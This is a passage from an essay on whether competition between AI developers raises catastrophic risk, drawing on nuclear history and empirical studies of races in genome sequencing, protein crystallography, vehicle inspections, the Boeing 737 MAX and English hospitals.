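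States and companies also have different ways out of a race. No government stands above America and China, but American AI companies are subject to a government that could impose the same limit on all of them. Companies can also merge or invest in each other. On the other hand, AI companies sell the technology they are worried about, so by holding back they give up income as well as a possible strategic advantage. America would have lost no commercial benefit by giving up the Super, because the advisory committee could foresee no civilian use for it. The nuclear comparison fits the rivalry between America and China better than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

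Verification may be the most important practical difference. A missile complex took about 18 months or more to build and stayed in place, so satellites had time to find it. Even then, two of the five confirmed or possible complexes American intelligence listed in 1961 were in places it had not previously suspected. Data centres are large enough to find and count, but finding one doesn't reveal what a company is training there or how well the model works. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy onto other machines. Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal research could do some of the work that satellites did, if rivals trusted their reports.

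Biological weapons may be a closer match for software, because a country can develop them in ordinary-looking laboratories. President Nixon announced in 1969 that America would give them up, and it destroyed its stocks. Belfield recounts that Soviet leaders nevertheless assumed America would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and, at least partly for that reason, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

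Some scholars object to the comparison because of what it might encourage. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talking about AI as a race for strategic advantage could itself make developers more likely to cut corners on safety. Belfield used the nuclear cases to give a similar warning in 2022, worrying that well-meaning AI experts would one day support a national crash programme, costing perhaps $84 billion a year, against a rival that might not be racing. Companies have since far exceeded that sum without a national programme. Goldman Sachs expects them to spend $7 trillion over five years, which averages about 17 times as much per year.

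AI companies are also less likely than Compton to be racing a rival that doesn't exist, because they can test the products their competitors regularly release. But they can't see how far a competitor's unreleased models have advanced, or whether that competitor would slow down if they did. A company that assumes its rival will race because the rival is able to is making the same mistake Compton made about Germany.

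## Evidence from races in science and industry

The race for the atomic bomb happened once, so nobody can compare it with a version in which America had no rival. Everyday competition provides better evidence because thousands of laboratories and firms do similar work under different amounts of pressure, and researchers can sometimes measure how people behave when a rival appears. None of the work being studied could have caused a catastrophe, so this evidence is relevant to induced risk only because it shows how strongly people respond to competitors and in which direction.

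### The human genome

In 1990 the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, set out to sequence the human genome by 2005 for about $3 billion. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would do it by 2001 for about a tenth as much. Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funded much of the British work, announced a large increase in its funding. The public project then changed its schedule twice in a year.

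| Date of plan | Rough draft due | Finished sequence due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before Celera | None planned | 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | Announced June 2000, published February 2001 | April 2003 |

The first drafts were rough. The public draft lacked about a tenth of the part of the genome that holds nearly all the genes, and it had around 150,000 gaps. Celera had planned to read each stretch of DNA ten times on average, but stopped at about five and added the public project's data to its own. The public project kept working after the announcement, and the finished version it described in 2004 had 341 gaps.

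Competition lowered the quality of the first version but probably not of the final one, because researchers could fill the gaps without starting again. Few flaws in a dangerous technology can be fixed so easily afterward.

Competition from Celera was only one reason the public project finished early. Much faster sequencing machines came onto the market in the same period, and Perkin-Elmer sold them to both sides. Two leaders of the public project, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had proposed a quicker, rougher approach in the mid-1990s but hadn't persuaded their colleagues. Celera's entry is the best explanation for the sudden decision to produce a draft, though better machines probably account for some of the two years saved on the finished sequence.

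Celera's entry also slowed some later work. The company restricted the use of its data until the public project had sequenced the same genes. The economist Heidi Williams estimated in 2013 that the restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20% to 30%.

### Protein structures

A single race can't show how much of the change came from the rival. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied thousands of smaller races in structural biology. To find the shape of a protein, scientists grow a crystal of it, fire X-rays at the crystal and fit a model to the resulting pattern. They upload the model to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure the same way.

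Hill and Stein combine three of these scores into an index of quality. One measures how much detail the X-ray data contain, and another measures how well the model predicts data that the scientists set aside. The third counts places where the protein's backbone bends at an implausible angle. The scores measure how well the scientists did the work, whether or not the protein is important.

Competition is harder to measure. The archive shows a race when one team's structure becomes public after another team has uploaded its own version of the same or a very similar protein. This happened to about 8% of the structures from university and company laboratories. But many scientists fear a rival who never appears, and they may hurry too. Hill and Stein therefore predicted how many citations each protein would attract, using only what scientists could have known before they started. They expected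 proteins with higher predicted citations to draw more competitors, and found that about 10% of the most promising proteins were in a race, compared with 6% of the least promising.

The table gives their main comparisons. "Promising" means at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, and "unpromising" means at the 10th. A standard deviation measures how much the quality scores vary from one structure to another.

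| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promising and unpromising proteins | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, minus the pattern among scientists who compete less | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human and other proteins | 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |
| Proteins in an observed race and all others | 5 months shorter | No clear difference |

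The effect on quality in the first row shrinks by only about a tenth after allowing for protein size, which is one way to check whether important proteins are simply harder to work on. The same senior scientist also tends to do worse work on promising proteins than on others, so the result isn't just due to careless scientists choosing famous problems.

The second row is a stronger answer. Governments and charities pay structural-genomics groups to map a wide range of proteins, and these groups care much less about being first. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. Both kinds of laboratory do work of similar quality on unpromising proteins. On promising ones, the structural-genomics groups take longer than usual, while the other laboratories hurry and produce worse work. Quality also falls somewhat in the structural-genomics groups,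 either because promising proteins are harder or because these scientists compete a little too. Subtracting their drop in quality from the other laboratories' drop removes the effect of difficulty, if difficulty affects both groups equally.

The last row is the weakest part of the case. Structures in an observed race were no worse than the rest, although the scientists finished them sooner. Hill and Stein attribute this to their noisy measure of competition, which counts scientists who feared a race but never had one as having no competitor. That is plausible, but it means the evidence on quality depends on indirect comparisons. The third row comes from one of these, which relies on human proteins attracting more competitors. Taken literally, it implies that a race that was certain to happen would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is too much to believe. Human proteins may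 differ in other ways, or a few extra races may indicate that many more scientists feared one.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that a rival was either very unlikely (under 10%) or very likely (over 90%). The scientists expected to spend 17 months on the project if a rival was unlikely and 11 months if one was likely. When a rival was likely, they planned only slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index that covered steps such as repeating key experiments. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most other fields.

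This is the closest the study comes to adding a second developer. The scientists said they would give up about a third of their time but few of the precautions on the list, so they resemble Gan's labs, which run out of time, more than Armstrong's teams, which choose to be less safe. However, their answers were hypothetical, and fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed the survey.

Later scientists closed about three quarters of the gap in quality, judging by the best available version of each structure. But they usually had to grow a new crystal and repeat the whole experiment, which cost around $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion in total since 1971, with a wider range if they allow for uncertainty in the cost per structure.

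The prize for winning is smaller than this behaviour suggests. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that winners get more attention but that losing teams are only 2.6% less likely to publish. People can therefore hurry a lot even when coming second is still worthwhile.

### Vehicle inspections

Many governments require drivers to have their cars tested for pollution and let private garages do the testing. Drivers want to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the test. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

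The effect of one more competitor was tiny, despite the paper's subtitle, *How Competition Corrupts Business Practices*. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) report in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that in these New York data, another garage within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 93%. They suspect the effect was small because New York garages already had so many rivals that one more hardly mattered.

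Chile offered a way to test this, because many of its towns had only one inspection company. The government decides when another may enter and awards each licence to the qualified bidder offering the lowest price. That bid becomes a maximum price, but according to the transport ministry no company has ever charged less. Stations can't advertise, run promotions or repair cars, so they have little to compete on besides their location and how easily they pass cars.

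Between 2015 and 2024, the government let additional companies into 13 of these markets. Barahona and colleagues compared results for the same older cars at the same stations before and after a new company entered, using towns with no new entrant as a control group. On average, entry raised the pass rate for pollution tests at existing stations from about 90% to 95%, which halved the share of cars they rejected. Pass rates for safety checks rose by a similar amount. The increase began about six months before the new station opened, perhaps because the existing one wanted a reputation for leniency by the time drivers had a choice.

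Most of the change came with the second company, and later entrants had much smaller effects. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, and also found no clear effect of having more competitors nearby. A study of a crowded market can therefore miss the damage done by the first rival.

Of the cases here, this one comes closest to measuring induced risk directly. A new station doesn't put more cars on the road, so any extra pollution comes from changed behaviour. Whether the strong claim holds depends on how honest the lone station was. An increase of 5 percentage points more than doubles the rate of wrongful passes if that station wrongly passed 2% of older cars, but not if it wrongly passed 8%. Barahona and colleagues treat the lone station as the honest benchmark, but nobody retested the cars.

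The stations also failed to coordinate on honesty, although it would have benefited them. They shared a fixed number of cars, so if both were lenient, neither gained business overall, and a company caught cheating could lose its licence. They failed even though there were often only two of them and state inspectors made unannounced visits every week. This weakens the case that two AI companies will hold back without an enforceable agreement. AI developers do have one reason for restraint that the stations lacked, because a catastrophe would hurt them too.

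The Chilean results come from only thirteen markets, and the government added stations mainly where the number of cars was growing. The estimates become smaller and less precise without an adjustment for each station's long-term trend. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% after entry, which supports the charge of cheating, but this figure comes from only seven markets with new entrants and is very uncertain. The rise was no longer statistically significant after two years. Traffic accidents didn't increase, perhaps because drivers who learn that their brakes are bad have their own reasons to fix them.

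### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Many people blame Boeing's race with Airbus. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treats that race as important, but as only one of five themes.

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing model with new, more efficient engines. The following month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that he didn't expect to do the same with the 737 and favoured an all-new aircraft around the end of the decade. That spring, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August, Boeing had committed to a 737 with new engines. An outside analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new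 design.

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. To counter that, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes a faulty reading made it push the nose down repeatedly.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure doesn't say how much each of these causes contributed, but its evidence links some of them to Airbus much more closely than others.

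| What went wrong | Link to Airbus | Other causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing put new engines on an old design | Strong, from the sequence of events | An all-new aircraft would have cost far more |
| It avoided simulator training for pilots | Moderate, because training would have made the aircraft costlier for airlines | Wrong assumptions about how fast pilots would react |
| It let MCAS rely on one sensor | Weak | Engineering errors, and managers who dismissed warnings |
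| It withheld information about MCAS | Weak to moderate, because disclosure might have led to more training | Secrecy, and rules that Boeing thought didn't require disclosure |
| The regulator missed the danger | None shown | Boeing employees did much of the checking on the regulator's behalf |

The first two rows show how a rival's product can start a chain of decisions that ends in an accident. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Taking that result seriously could have meant more training, and managers had made avoiding that a principle of the programme. They also hung countdown clocks in a conference room to keep staff on schedule.

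Boeing had similar problems when competition from Airbus was not the obvious cause. In 2013, battery fires grounded its 787 Dreamliner, an all-new design, and investigators also found poor oversight and mistaken safety assumptions in that case. Current and former employees told the committee's staff that Boeing had put finance ahead of engineering since a merger in 1997. Airbus faced the same competition and also put new engines on an old model, yet its A320neo had no comparable pair of crashes. Competition gave Boeing a reason to hurry, and weaknesses at Boeing and its regulator made hurrying much more dangerous.

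The investigation drew on about 600,000 pages of records, but it provides limited evidence about competition. Democratic staff wrote the report, and its account of the call from American Airlines comes from a newspaper. "Production pressure" also includes demands from shareholders and the difficulty of filling a huge number of orders, which a monopoly might also face. Airbus had competed with Boeing for decades, so the case concerns a rival's new product rather than the arrival of a second company. Without Airbus, Boeing might have kept selling the previous 737 for longer.

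By January 2020, the 737 MAX crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, far more than the roughly $7 billion it had saved by not designing a new aircraft. The risk of such losses didn't make Boeing careful enough, presumably because its managers thought a crash was very unlikely. AI executives could make the same error, even though a catastrophe would harm them too.

### English hospitals

Competition can also save lives. In 2006 the English National Health Service began offering patients who needed planned treatment a choice of several hospitals. The government set the price of each treatment, and the money went to the hospital that treated the patient. Hospitals could no longer attract patients by being cheaper, so they had to offer something better.

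Two research teams compared hospitals with many nearby competitors to hospitals with few, before and after the change. Zack Cooper and colleagues reported in 2011 that deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell faster afterwards in the more competitive areas, by about 0.3 percentage points more per year. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper also found lower death rates and shorter stays where competition was stronger, without higher spending.

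Critics objected that people having heart attacks don't choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them to a nearby one. Defenders replied that deaths from heart attacks indicate how well a whole hospital is run, and that competing for planned operations might improve a hospital's management in general. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later found support for this reply by using the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals where an election will be close, which leaves some areas with more hospitals for reasons unrelated to quality. They estimated that one more rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and improved survival after heart attacks.

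The benefits weren't universal. For hip and knee replacements, Giuseppe Moscelli and colleagues found that the same reform led to more emergency readmissions.

England had also tried competition in the 1990s, under very different rules. Hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that paid for treatment, and those bodies could see prices and waiting times much more easily than death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in 2008 that competition in that period shortened waiting times but raised deaths from heart attacks. Competition among the same hospitals seems to have increased deaths under the 1990s rules and reduced them under the later ones, although other things changed between the two reforms, including a large rise in health spending.

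### What decides the direction

The absence of price competition doesn't make rivalry safe by itself, because Chilean inspection stations didn't undercut each other either. Providers in both countries competed instead on what their customers wanted, which was good treatment for patients and a certificate for drivers.

| Case | What buyers or judges could easily see | Who bore the harm | Reward for being first | Effect of competition |
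| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human genome | Speed, then gaps in the data | Other researchers | Prestige, and patents for Celera | Faster, rougher at first |
| Protein structures | Who published first | Later researchers | Moderate | Faster, lower quality |
| Car inspections | Whether the car passed | The public | None | More leniency |
| 737 MAX | Price, fuel use, training needs | Passengers and crew, then Boeing | Large early orders | A hurried design |
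| English hospitals, 1990s | Prices and waiting times | Patients | None | More deaths |
| English hospitals, after 2006 | General reputation, some quality data | Patients | None | Fewer deaths |

Competition improved safety only where customers would suffer from poor quality, could learn something about the quality, and couldn't trade quality for a lower price. When one of these conditions failed, competitors tended to cut what customers couldn't see or didn't care about. This pattern fits the evidence, but it comes from only six cases and hasn't been tested.

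A reward for being first is a separate reason to rush. Structural biologists can check the quality of each other's work far better than an airline can check an aircraft's software, but they still hurry because a better structure published second earns less credit. Making safety visible may therefore do little in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. But removing the prize wouldn't necessarily make competitors careful, since the inspection stations cut corners without one.

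### How AI companies compare

For everyday faults, AI companies look somewhat like the English hospitals after 2006, because customers suffer from these faults and can often notice them. But AI companies compete on price, which gives them a reason to spend less on any aspect of quality that customers don't check.

For catastrophic risk, AI companies look more like the inspection stations, because customers can't judge the danger and most of the victims wouldn't be customers. Researchers in structural biology hurried for a modest reward, and the reward for being first in AI may be much larger. Nobody could repair a catastrophe afterwards the way the genome researchers repaired their draft. A second developer could therefore make AI products visibly better while making the worst outcome more likely.

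A competitor halved the rejections at Chilean emissions-testing stations, but the size of that effect doesn't apply to AI development. The effect was large partly because the stations had so little to lose by being lenient. An AI company that skipped a safety test would risk its own survival, and its staff care about the result in a way that a garage's staff may not care about exhaust fumes. The 737 MAX is a closer match in this respect, and there competition did the most damage when combined with weak oversight.

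Outside auditors are a more direct counterpart in AI to the inspection stations. The White House Accord leaves open who will choose a company's auditors. If AI companies can choose among competing auditors, the auditors will be in the same position as the stations, serving customers who want to pass while the public bears the risk. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area a single inspection company, or assigning drivers to a station and making them pay to switch. By the same reasoning, a government or a joint industry body should assign auditors to AI companies, because competition for clients could weaken the checks meant to protect the public from the race between developers.

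### Races that nobody remembers

People remember the 737 MAX because it crashed. If 10 of every 100 industrial races ended in disaster, historians might write about nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. A reader of their histories would then conclude that half of all races end in disaster, when the true figure is 10%.

A list of famous races also leaves out disasters that happened without competition. The Soviet state designed and ran the Chernobyl nuclear plant with no competing supplier, and secrecy and weak oversight contributed to the accident there, as they did to the Boeing crashes. To learn whether competition makes disasters more likely, researchers would need to compare how often they happen with and without it. Airliners became much safer during the decades when Boeing and Airbus competed. This doesn't prove that competition helped, but it does show that two crashes are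 weak evidence about its average effect.

The studies of proteins, inspections and hospitals avoid most of this problem because they use nearly all the records in a field, including the unremarkable ones. They still have a milder bias, because economists look for places where competition is likely to matter and easy to measure, and journals prefer clear results. Without the Chilean evidence, readers of the New York study might remember its claim about corruption and forget that adding a garage changed fewer than one inspection result in a thousand.

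A different bias makes the record look too reassuring. Historians can study only races that humanity survived, so the record can't include one that caused human extinction. The harms that researchers have measured, such as gaps in data, dirty exhausts and deaths after heart attacks, are also common enough to count. A competitor might reduce all of these harms on average and still raise the chance of a disaster too rare to appear in the data.
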